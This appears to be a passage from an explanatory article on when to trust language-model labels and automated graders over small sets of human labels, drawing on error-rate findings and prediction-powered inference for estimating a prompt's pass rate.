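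The 31% somewhat overstates the harm, because the human labels also come from a sample. When their p-value is close to 0.05, where error rates approached 70%, a fresh set of texts might also have changed the conclusion. The study also used Llama 3, GPT-4o and other models of that period, and current models probably make fewer labelling mistakes. But even accurate models led to some wrong conclusions in the study, and a researcher using a newer model can still try ten prompts and report only one.

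### When to use the hand labels alone

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false positive rate fell to about 10%, though so few labels will also miss many real differences. Mixing human and machine labels without a correction gave a false positive rate of 30% to 40%, even with 100,000 machine labels. Statistical corrections brought the rate down to the intended level but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points.

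Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a single pass rate with a and b is more accurate than using the same number of random hand labels alone. Even with unlimited machine verdicts, if a equals b, both must be at least 85% when half the outputs are good, and about 96% when 95% are good. They used Chatbot Arena votes to test seven language models as graders, and hand labels alone were more accurate than the correction with any of them. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to make the correction more accurate.

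When a prompt mostly works, conditions usually don't favour adding an automated grader to the hand labels. With a random sample, the hand labels alone give a better estimate if the grader is mediocre, if very few of the labelled outputs are bad, or if nobody has measured the grader on outputs from the current prompt. Prediction-powered inference with a tuned λ can beat them, but at the shop it only saves labelling about 42 more emails, which takes roughly an hour. The saving is worth more when a doctor has to do the labelling.

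The grader may still be useful for finding failures. If about 700 of the 5,000 outputs are bad, a grader with a = 0.9 and b = 0.8 would flag roughly 1,000 outputs, and more than half of those would be bad. The builder can read a few dozen of the flagged outputs to learn what is going wrong, while still reporting 60 out of 70 as the pass rate.
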